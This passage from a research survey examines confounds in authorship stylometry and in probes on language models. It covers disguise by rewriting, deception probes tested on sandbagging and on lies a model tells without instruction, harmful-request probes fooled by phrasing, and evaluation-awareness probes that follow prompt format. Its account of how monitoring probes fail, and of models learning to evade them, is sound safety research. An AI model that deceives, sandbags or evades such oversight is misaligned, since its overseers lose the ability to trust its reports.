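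Most of the information these models need is therefore available without content words. A model trained on ordinary text may not use the same cues, because it can also use content words, which is easier. Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can remove all the content from a text while keeping its style, so even their masked models probably learned something about topic.

A more direct approach is to train a model to make the topic hard to recover, as Bischoff and colleagues did with fandoms. In a targeted search in September 2026, Wang found no other use of this method for identifying authors.

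### Is topic fair evidence of authorship?

A model that ignores topic may discard real evidence. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of two posts in one conversation, one mentioning *my husband* and the other *my wife*. The same person is unlikely to have written both, but the evidence for this is in the content rather than the style. People also differ in their interests. If an anonymous post is about restoring church organs and only one of the suspects has ever written about that subject, an investigator should take that into account.

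The strength of such a clue depends on who else might have written the text. In the Reddit data, pairs of posts by the same author came from the same forum more than 20 times as often as pairs by random different authors. A shared forum is therefore strong evidence when the alternative is a random stranger, but it doesn't help to choose between suspects who all belong to that forum. A verification score of 0.79 on random pairs would badly mislead an investigator who had found the suspects by looking through the forum's members. The investigator would be counting the topic twice, first to draw up the list and then as evidence against someone on it.

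Topic is also easy to change. People take up new interests, and someone who wants to hide can avoid a favorite subject more easily than a habit of punctuation. An investigator could assess topic and style separately, using a content-controlled model for style, and decide how much weight to give topic in each case. A single LUAR score doesn't allow this because it doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from each.

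Topic is weaker evidence of deception than of authorship. A language model may lie more often about some topics than others, but someone monitoring it needs to know whether a particular reply is deceptive. A probe that relies only on topic would give the same score to a lie and an honest answer about the same subject.

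## What happens when the writing style itself is changed?

The methods described so far assume that people write in their usual way, but someone who wants to stay anonymous may not. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) describes an employee who publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at a company with 100 staff. If the employer gathers about 6,500 words of each person's reports and emails, a good classifier could probably identify the writer. The employee can make this harder by disguising their style. Brennan and colleagues call this adversarial stylometry, the use of deception in writing style to affect the result of a stylometric analysis.

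Deliberately changing writing style has three classic forms. In obfuscation, writers try not to sound like themselves. In imitation, they try to sound like a particular other person, who may then get the blame. In machine translation, software translates the text into another language and back, which ideally changes the wording but not the meaning.

Disguising an author's style may take few changes. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kacmarcik and Gamon, who shifted the attribution of the disputed Federalist papers from Madison to Hamilton with 14 changes per thousand words. Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the counts given to the classifier rather than the essays, so they didn't show that a person could make those changes and still produce readable prose.

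### Can ordinary people disguise their writing?

Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. Each submitted at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing, then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. For the obfuscation passage, they described their neighborhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. For the imitation passage, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then described their day in his style. The whole task took about an hour.

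The researchers trained three classifiers on the existing writing. One was a small neural network that used nine measures, such as average sentence length. Another was a support vector machine with 557 features, including 403 function words. The third compared the vocabulary of two texts, giving more weight to words with many synonyms, since a writer's choice among synonyms is better evidence of who wrote the text.

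On the participants' ordinary writing, the support vector machine identified the right author about 83% of the time with all 45 candidates. On the obfuscated passages, it was the only classifier that did better than guessing. When the researchers added McCarthy as a candidate, classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, though the support vector machine generally made this mistake half as often as the others. Most participants had simply used shorter sentences and plainer words.

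Machine translation was less effective. Brennan and colleagues tested it on ordinary writing from an earlier group of 12 authors. A round trip through Japanese reduced the support vector machine's accuracy from 65.1% to 46%, but the synonym method scored 84.5% before translation and 84.8% after.

The synonym method may have been relying on topic. It excludes the 319 most common words, so it mostly compares content words, many of which stay the same when a text is translated into another language and back. The obfuscated passages were all about a new subject, and the method did no better than guessing on those passages.

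The change of subject also makes the main result hard to interpret. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on each person's existing writing, in which several passages often shared a topic. The disguised passages were on assigned topics, so accuracy would probably have fallen even if nobody had disguised their writing.

*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2022) repeated the study with new participants and a control group. All participants described their neighborhood, but they were randomly assigned to obfuscate their style (27 people), imitate McCarthy (17) or write without any instruction about style (21). With ten candidates, random guessing would be 10% accurate. Attribution accuracy was about 40% for the control group and about 20% for each kind of disguise.

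Disguise does work, but the original study overstated its effect. The same kind of classifier scored 83% on the original participants' existing writing but only 40% on the control group's, even though it had 45 candidates to choose from in the first test and ten in the second. Different people took part in the two studies, but the new subject and setting seem to have reduced accuracy more than the disguise did.

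Translation also worked better the second time. Google had replaced its translation system by then, and a round trip through Japanese now reduced accuracy about as much as imitation did. A classifier that worked on text translated with 2012 software might therefore fail on text translated with later software, even if people's writing hadn't changed. Some misspellings, such as *optomistic*, survived translation and could still identify a writer.

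### Can a classifier recognize a disguise?

Knowing that a text is disguised may help an investigator even if they can't identify the writer. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes an experiment on the earlier collection of 12 authors, in which a program correctly labeled five of six disguised documents and 22 of 28 undisguised ones.

Six disguised documents are too few for a reliable estimate. The false alarms would also be a serious problem in practice. If one document in a hundred were disguised, a program with these error rates would flag about 22 of the hundred, and 21 of those would be undisguised.

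The program may have been detecting the writing assignment rather than disguise. In this collection, the disguised passages describe a neighborhood or the writer's day, while the undisguised ones come from school essays, work reports and similar documents. A deception probe could similarly learn to detect the system prompt instead of deception.

### Rewriting by language models

Many people now unintentionally change their style when they ask a language model to improve their writing. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) measured how this affects attribution. They trained classifiers on people's original texts, then tested the classifiers on other texts by the same people, before and after Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, rewrote those texts for clarity and professionalism.

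One classifier was a support vector machine that used counts of words and character n-grams. The other was LUAR, the neural model that represents an author's texts as a vector. The table gives their accuracy.

| Texts | Authors | Word and character counts, original | Word and character counts, rewritten | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.0% | 42.5% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
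| Work email | 20 | 93.8% | 65.1% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| Reuters news | 25 | 91.0% | 81.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

When a small Qwen model rewrote the texts, LUAR's accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points on blogs but by only one point on Reuters news, a drop that was not statistically significant. Rewriting by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash also caused large losses on blogs, of 58.5 and 60.5 points. An ordinary grammar corrector reduced accuracy by only 15 points, so the size of the loss depends on the kind of editing. Asking the rewriting model to preserve the author's voice helped a little, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the authors.

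More text from the same person didn't solve the problem. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified all of them from eight original posts, but its accuracy with rewritten posts leveled off at about 50%.

The Reuters result is useful as a diagnostic because attribution that survives a large change of style was probably based on topic. Each journalist covered a fixed beat, and when an assistant rewrites an article about a company's profits, the new version is still about that company's profits. Rewriting is the reverse of a cross-topic test, which changes the topic and leaves the style alone. In the sport and politics example, if rewriting destroyed the authors' stylistic habits, the style rule would fall from 80% to chance, but the topic rule would still score 95%.

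Another possible explanation is that rewriting barely changed the journalists' style, because news articles are already clear and professional. This may be partly right, since the classifier based on word and character counts lost only 10 points on news, against 38.5 on blogs. But both that classifier and one that used only function words lost accuracy on news, so rewriting did remove some evidence of style, and LUAR did just as well without it.

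LUAR computed its vectors the same way for the blogs and the news. But the bloggers wrote about many subjects, so their topics distinguished them less than the journalists' beats did. Whether a classifier relies on topic can therefore depend on the candidate authors as well as the model.

The test had only 100 news articles, so the one-point loss comes from a single article. Something other than topic could also have survived rewriting, such as the order in which a journalist presents the facts. Wang suggests checking how well a classifier can identify these journalists from topic alone, which none of the studies in the survey had done.

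### What does a paraphrase remove?

A large drop in accuracy after rewriting is harder to interpret, because rewriting can remove content along with style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) compared three prompts for rewriting texts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The unguided prompt asked only for a paraphrase, and the semi-guided prompt asked for a neutral style. The guided prompt gave the model a profile of the author's habits and told it to suppress them. The model had written this profile after reading five of the author's texts, and it covered sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation.

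The table shows the F1 score (0 to 100) of classifiers trained on the original texts. It also shows how similar in meaning the rewritten texts are to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | F1, ten bloggers | Similarity, blogs | F1, nine reviewers | Similarity, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 1 | 76.8 | 1 |
| Unguided paraphrase | 36.6 | 0.752 | 29.4 | 0.791 |
| Neutral style, no profile | 24.1 | 0.694 | 22.6 | 0.746 |
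| Guided by a profile | 26.0 | 0.702 | 20.8 | 0.709 |

Unguided paraphrase already accounted for most of the loss. Asking for a neutral style hid the authors better, and adding a profile then helped slightly with reviews and hurt slightly with blogs. On reviews, a profile that described only sentence length worked about as well as the full one (19.3). This doesn't prove that the reviewers were identifiable by sentence length, because the model may have changed other features while adjusting it.

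The prompts that hid the authors best also changed the meaning most. In one example, a blogger's *article on human stupidity* became a *piece about human behavior patterns*. The new phrase is more neutral in style but vaguer about the subject. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower F1 can reflect lost content as well as a hidden style, and suspect their classifier used both content and style.

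Wang and colleagues, who trained LUAR-type models on masked text, also tested such models on paraphrases. They used an automatic paraphraser based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and kept only the half of each author's texts whose meaning the paraphraser preserved best. The score is again the average of 1/rank, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares models trained on different numbers of Reddit users.

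| Training authors | Original texts | Paraphrased texts | Loss | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 | 0.188 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 90% |
| About 1 million | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.237 | 90% |
| About 5 million | 0.293 | 0.032 | 0.261 | 89% |

Paraphrasing reduced performance more for models trained on more authors. A paraphrase keeps most of the content, so a model that relied more on topic should lose less. Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained on more authors do better partly because they are more sensitive to style.

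That conclusion is less certain because, as the last column shows, all three models lost about nine-tenths of their score. The better models may have lost more only because they started with higher scores. The results suggest that all three depended heavily on something that paraphrasing removes, but they don't suggest that the better models depended on it more.

Paraphrasing probably removed style. On the same Reddit texts, it lowered the score of SentenceBERT, the model of meaning that Sawatphol and colleagues used to measure topic leakage, only from 0.043 to 0.026. The model trained on a million authors fell from 0.263 to the same 0.026. Wang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a paraphrase preserved the meaning and how far the right author fell in the ranking.

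### Accidental and chosen changes

A blogger who turns on a writing assistant and a whistleblower who disguises a letter both change their style, but only the whistleblower chooses the change to defeat a classifier. A test on texts from many bloggers estimates how often a classifier fails under ordinary changes, but it is weak evidence of whether someone could find a change that makes the classifier fail.

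Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of random rewrites, so it is 98% accurate on them. A writer who makes 100 independent attempts and can check each one against the classifier has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding one that works. Real attempts aren't independent and writers often can't check them, but a writer who knows what the classifier measures may need far fewer than 100.

Wang describes style-based detectors of AI-generated text that kept an AUROC of about 0.95 against language models trained to fool a different kind of detector. A paraphraser trained against the style features themselves defeated the style-based detectors on single documents, though combining several documents from the same source restored much of their accuracy. The high AUROC had therefore shown only that they could resist an attack designed for a different kind of detector. *Forging LLM Authorship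 Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) similarly finds that when the task is to identify which language model wrote a text, high accuracy on unmodified text does not guarantee high accuracy after targeted rewriting.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether it aims to hide the author or to imitate someone else. In one study that Wang reports, ordinary language models hid the author from a neural verification program in 83% and 92% of cases, and imitated a chosen author in 78% of cases on fan fiction. In another, GPT-4o's imitations of people's emails, text messages and social media posts failed to fool established programs, including LUAR. A model's success at hiding an author is therefore weak evidence that it can imitate another one.

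Average results can also hide large differences between authors. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that simply asking a language model to disguise a text worked very well for some authors and barely at all for others, so someone who relied on the average could still be easy to identify.

Developers can recover some of a classifier's accuracy if they know how people are disguising their texts. When Khan and colleagues retrained their review classifier on rewritten text, its F1 rose from about 21 to 35, still less than half of the original 77. But a writer who learned of the retraining could switch to another kind of rewriting.

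A classifier that a determined person can fool may still be useful when nobody has a reason to try. Brennan and colleagues recommend testing stylometry on disguised texts when someone might have a reason to hide their authorship. They also advise against relying on it in sensitive cases unless disguise is very unlikely. The same distinction matters for behavioral probes, because training a language model against a probe can teach the model to evade it.

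## Do probes on language models make the same mistake?

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe that several later studies use as a baseline. As in Bajwa and Poesio's training data, each fact appears under both an honest and a deceptive system prompt. The probe doesn't use the last five tokens of each reply, so it can't simply learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

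*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 both when the model concealed insider trading and when it sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities. The training data contained only simple facts, so the probe must have learned something that carries over to new subjects.

But the probe also flagged some honest replies, and Parrack and colleagues (2025) found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Presumably, a model prepares to make something up both when it is told to be deceptive and when it is writing a story.

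Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. They also trained probes with 23 other pairs of system prompts, most of which described a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The table gives the AUROC for five of the test sets and the average across all ten.

| What the model does | Original prompts | Best of the 23 other pairs |
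|---|---|---|
| Lies because a prompt tells it to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreads disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeats a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbags | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The probe from the original prompts was nearly perfect on lies the model was prompted to tell, close to guessing on sandbagging, and worse than guessing on lies told under pressure. The scores in the right-hand column are inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each test set after seeing the results. When they instead used a few separate examples to pick one pair for all ten sets, the average was 0.721.

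A probe trained on 80% of a test set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. As in authorship research, testing on held-out examples from the same collection would have hidden the problem.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes, varying the system prompts, training facts, layer and tokens. The system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the training facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. However, each fact appeared under both an honest and a deceptive prompt, so the facts could not have helped a probe tell the two apart. A probe that detected traces of the prompt's wording would produce the same result.

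### Lies that no prompt asked for

If a probe detects the instruction to lie, it should do worse on models that lie without being told to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe and tested it on models trained to hide something. One model behaved as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.85 when a prompt told models to lie and 0.52 for the models trained to lie. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but its threshold was wrong for the models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

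The probe also did poorly when a system prompt, rather than training, gave an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender. Its balanced accuracy was 0.5 and its AUROC was 0.68, so training alone does not explain why the probe was bad at detecting this kind of lie.

Cooney and colleagues also found a problem with the threshold in the original work. That work had reported that the probe caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The published code calculated the threshold from single-token scores, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The correction doesn't change the AUROC results.

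*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. Its lie detector had an AUROC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the deceptive replies in the test came from models given an added instruction to deceive. The detector separated those replies from truthful ones almost perfectly but barely detected the lies that models told spontaneously.

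The overall scores don't show this because spontaneous lies made up only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive replies (271 of 2,979) and 4% of the larger model's (122 of 2,928). A detector that was perfect on instructed lies but performed at chance on spontaneous ones would still have had an AUROC of about 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one.

The detector may be responding to the instruction itself, but models may also lie more blatantly when told to. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing honest and false replies given under the same system prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues found that several lie detectors fail this test.

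### Harmful requests

Other probes are meant to detect harmful requests before a model answers them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe was a support vector machine that used the activations at the last token of a request. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the training collections.

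Probes gave very different results on requests from new collections. Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmless requests from the Alpaca collection and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They caught between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. One probe flagged none of the requests in HarmBench but 10.2% of the harmless requests in Dolly, also a new collection.

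The grammar of the training data may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most of Alpaca consists of instructions, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. AdvBench's harmful requests are instructions, so the link between grammar and harm would be reversed in the test, just as the link between author and topic was in the swapped collection of sport and politics texts.

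Wang and colleagues next asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in requests with harmless ones without changing the grammar or length, so that *How to make a bomb* became *How to make a bread*. A probe that detects harm should classify the new request as harmless.

For Gemma-3-4b, with Dolly as the harmless training data, accuracy fell from 99.3–100% on the original requests to 18–37% on the cleaned ones. Across all three models in this experiment and both collections of harmless training data, accuracy on the cleaned requests ranged from 8% to 37%, so the probes classified most of these harmless requests as harmful.

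To check whether phrasing was responsible, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite the cleaned requests with different words and sentence structures. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca.

| Model | Source of the requests | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
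| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The cleaned and paraphrased requests are equally harmless, so the probes must have been responding to how the cleaned requests were phrased. This is the reverse of the usual error in authorship research, where classifiers meant to detect style detected content instead.

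The result is convincing, but a few cleaned requests may have been strange enough to look suspicious, since the instructions to GPT-4o gave *lauder clothes* as a replacement for *launder money*. Paraphrasing the harmful requests too would make the test more complete. If the probes then classified the paraphrases as harmless, they would be relying almost entirely on phrasing.

Wang and colleagues identified trigger words as a second cue. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless requests containing alarming words, such as *How to kill a Python process*. That example is also phrased like many harmful questions, so both cues may have contributed.

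Two other experiments in the same paper are weaker evidence. In the first, a simple classifier that counted words and word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out requests. This shows that a classifier can tell those collections apart without understanding harm, but it doesn't show that the probes used the same words. In the second, the language models classified 96.5% to 100% of requests correctly when asked directly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they asked about the original requests, where phrasing and trigger words would also have given the right answer. Asking about the cleaned requests would have been a better test.

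Later work suggests that such probes detect more than words, though not reliably. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

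### Is it a test or just a multiple-choice question?

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova separated the purpose of a prompt from its format by crossing the two, as Mikros and Argiri had crossed authors with topics. This required four groups of prompts:

- **Evaluation in benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic.
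- **Evaluation in casual format:** the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- **Deployment (ordinary use) in casual format:** the first messages of real users' chats, from a collection called ShareGPT.
- **Deployment in benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured problems.

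The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages. Devbunova therefore selected chat messages that matched the questions in length, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova trained the standard probe on only these two groups, using activations from the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a second probe on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

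| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' chat messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe always or nearly always followed the format. The results were almost the same in every layer Devbunova reported, from the 8th to the 31st.

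The standard probe was evidently responding to the benchmark template, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and not to writing style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in a formal, academic tone but left them as free-form requests, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. It still classified formal messages in benchmark format as evaluations about 90% of the time.

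When rewriting the messages, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer along with the question, which initially hid part of this effect. With those answers present, the standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Removing the answers raised the figure to about 94%.

### Did training on all four groups solve the problem?

Training on all four groups cut the error on reformatted messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. But Devbunova tested the new probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so the probe could have succeeded by recognizing where each prompt came from. Format no longer predicted the label, but source still predicted it perfectly. On Liu and colleagues' α scale, where 0 means that a confound fully determines the label and 1 means that it gives no information about the label, adding the two groups raised α for format from 0 to 1 (if the groups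 were the same size) but left α for source at 0.

The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. A MuTual prompt is just the opening line of a conversation, which gives little sign that anyone is being tested. But it looks different from a request to a chatbot, and that would be enough to separate MuTual from ShareGPT. In the benchmark format, the probe could have distinguished DeepSeek-V3's prose from that of the people who wrote the original questions. Training on all four groups may therefore have replaced a confound of format with one of writing style.

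Devbunova tried both probes on only one kind of new material, 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Both probes classified every request as deployment, which was wrong by the labels used in training because these are benchmark prompts. The extra training groups made no difference. An earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues (2025), however, found that probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks as evaluations. A bare harmful request, with no template around it, arguably gives a model no reason to suspect a test.

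A better check would use a format and a source both absent from the training data, such as an exam question inside an email. Bischoff and colleagues did the equivalent by training on two fandoms and testing on a third. *Latent Undertow* (2026) shows how much a new source can matter. It trained probes on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, leaving out each dataset in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy across the held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation.

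It is also debatable whether the standard probe was wrong about the reformatted messages. A user's question with four lettered options added looks like a test, and a probe for test awareness is supposed to detect whether the model represents its situation as a test, regardless of where the prompt came from.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models directly whether prompts from Devbunova's four groups were evaluations. The best model's AUROC was only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491. It classified the prompts by format, getting over 90% of the real benchmark questions right but almost none of the reformatted chat messages. If these answers reflect the model's beliefs about its situation, the standard probe was measuring those beliefs correctly, and the probe trained on all four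 groups was measuring something else.

Nayan and colleagues also found evidence that a model's activations can contain more information than its answers show. In another experiment, probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts even though the models' answers became worse than guessing. But a probe can keep such a high score whenever rewriting leaves some other difference between the two classes intact.

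### How much depends on the wording?

Researchers have also used these probes to compare models, for example to find out whether larger ones are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that scores rose with model size, while Manek (2026) reported the opposite. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that one experiment can produce either result, depending on the wording of the prompts.

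Noël wrote six introductions telling a model that it was being evaluated and six telling it that it was in ordinary use. Each of the 36 possible pairs gave a probe, made by subtracting the average activations under one introduction from those under the other. The tasks that followed the introductions were identical. Noël then applied the probes to 400 existing prompts labeled as testing or deployment and calculated

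score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|.

The score is 0 for guessing and 0.5 for perfect separation. A probe that ranks every prompt the wrong way round also scores 0.5, because the formula ignores the direction of the ranking.

The table shows how four sizes of Qwen2.5 score on three of the pairs. All three pairs use the same evaluation introduction, which says that human supervisors are watching. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

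| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the differences between pairs weren't random noise. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half and calculated each pair's trend on each half, the two sets of trends agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also had positive correlations for some pairs and negative ones for others.

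The ranking of the four models changed almost completely from one pair to another. The largest model ranked first on 14 pairs and the smallest on 11. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.066. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

More test prompts would hardly help. Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison between models as

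σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × wording)/*k* + σ²(model × prompt)/*n* + σ²(rest)/(*kn*)],

where *k* is the number of wordings, *n* the number of sets of test prompts, and each σ² a variance. The second term is large because different wordings favor different models, and only a larger *k* reduces it. With one wording and one set of test prompts, the reliability was 0.018, where researchers usually want at least 0.80. Unlimited test prompts would raise it to just 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Even if models differed as much as the published scores suggest, a sound comparison would need about nine wordings.

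The low reliability may be partly due to the choice of models. If four sizes of one model are about equally aware of being tested, no measurement could rank them consistently. When Noël repeated the experiment on Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the reliability of a comparison within one family was still low, ranging from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families.

The 400 test prompts are also confounded, because the testing examples are multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples are real users' requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions for four models by Manek's method, but randomly swapped the labels within each pair of training examples, so that the directions carried no information about testing. These directions still reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. Noël points out that these results show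 that a score from a single wording is a poor measure of whether models can tell when they are being tested, not that models can't tell.

Natarajan and colleagues' result for deception probes fits this pattern, since the system prompts used in training mattered far more than anything else they varied. Carefully matching the training examples doesn't remove this dependence on the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) argues that its probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features because the 16 pairs of prompts used to build it match in style, length and topic. But Noël's tasks were identical within each pair, and changing the introductions still turned the probe's direction by about 68 degrees on average. Matching keeps topic and length from becoming cues, but the probe can still pick up on the words that announce a test.

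*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested, on four benchmarks, whether four directions built from contrasting prompts could predict when a model would produce a marker. Their median AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four directions did worse than guessing on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But one scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, so a researcher who had tested it only there would have thought it worked well.

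## Does training a probe on several styles make it work on others?

If a probe depends on the wording of its training data, an obvious remedy is to vary the wording. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this by training probes on several writing styles, using four Google Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The models answered factual questions under two kinds of system prompt, one asking for honest answers and the other for intentionally false ones. Kumar recorded the activations at the last token, after the model had finished its answer, and fitted a logistic regression to each layer. The layer that worked best ranged from the 8th of 26 in the smallest model to the 33rd of 34 in the 4-billion-parameter one.

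Kumar then tested the best probes on eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. For two of the models, Kumar also trained new probes on the plain text plus four styles and tested them on the other four. The table gives the AUROC, averaged across styles when a result covers more than one.

| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
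|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Plain text | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Plain text | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Plain text and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Plain text and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The larger model's plain-text probe fell from a perfect score to an average of 0.485, which is no better than guessing. That average could come from a probe that guesses in every style, or from one that ranks most answers correctly in some styles and backwards in others.

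This failure differs from the one in the sport and politics example, where topic predicted the author. In Kumar's plain-text data, the honest and deceptive answers were both plain, so style could not predict the label, and the probe could not have learned to associate pirate speech with deception. The probe found some difference between the honest and deceptive answers, but its training data didn't show whether that difference would hold in another style.

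### Was narrow training data the cause?

Training the probe on four styles apparently helped it with four others. That should not happen if the model represents deception so differently in each style that no linear probe could detect it in all of them. Instead, there may be a usable signal in every style, which the probe missed because plain text offered it other cues that worked just as well. Kumar therefore blames the collapse on "distributional narrowness rather than an architectural limitation."

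Kumar explains the effect of model size in the same way. Probes trained on plain text did worse on new styles when the model was larger. After training on several styles, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the one on the 4-billion-parameter model, so the trend probably came from the training data rather than from deception becoming harder to read as models grow. Kumar did not repeat the multi-style training with the other two model sizes.

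A linear probe can separate the two conditions in styles it was not trained on, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the added styles. Kumar's reported gains, 0.220 and 0.498, compare the plain-text probe's average over all eight styles with the new probe's average over only four. If those four were easier than the rest, the reported gains are too large.

For the smaller model, the averages are consistent with the plain-text probe being perfect on the four unseen styles and averaging 0.518 on the others. That is unlikely, and it cannot explain the result for the larger model. The larger model's plain-text probe could have averaged at most 0.97 on any four styles, and only if it ranked every pair of answers in the other four in the wrong order. Scores for both probes on the same four styles would show the true gain.

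There are 70 ways to choose four styles out of eight, and published descriptions of the experiment mention only one. The choice could matter a good deal because pirate, Shakespearean and poetic language all use unusual vocabulary, so a probe trained on two of them may easily generalize to the third. Leaving all three out of training would be a harder test. Patel and colleagues' style model had a similar problem. It generalized to new features that overlapped with familiar ones, such as formality, but not to contractions.

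The new probes presumably also had more training examples. More plain text would hardly have raised a plain-text score that was already close to 1, but it might have made the probe's weights more stable. Comparing the new probes with a plain-text probe trained on the same number of examples would separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Sapkota and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared one training topic with five.

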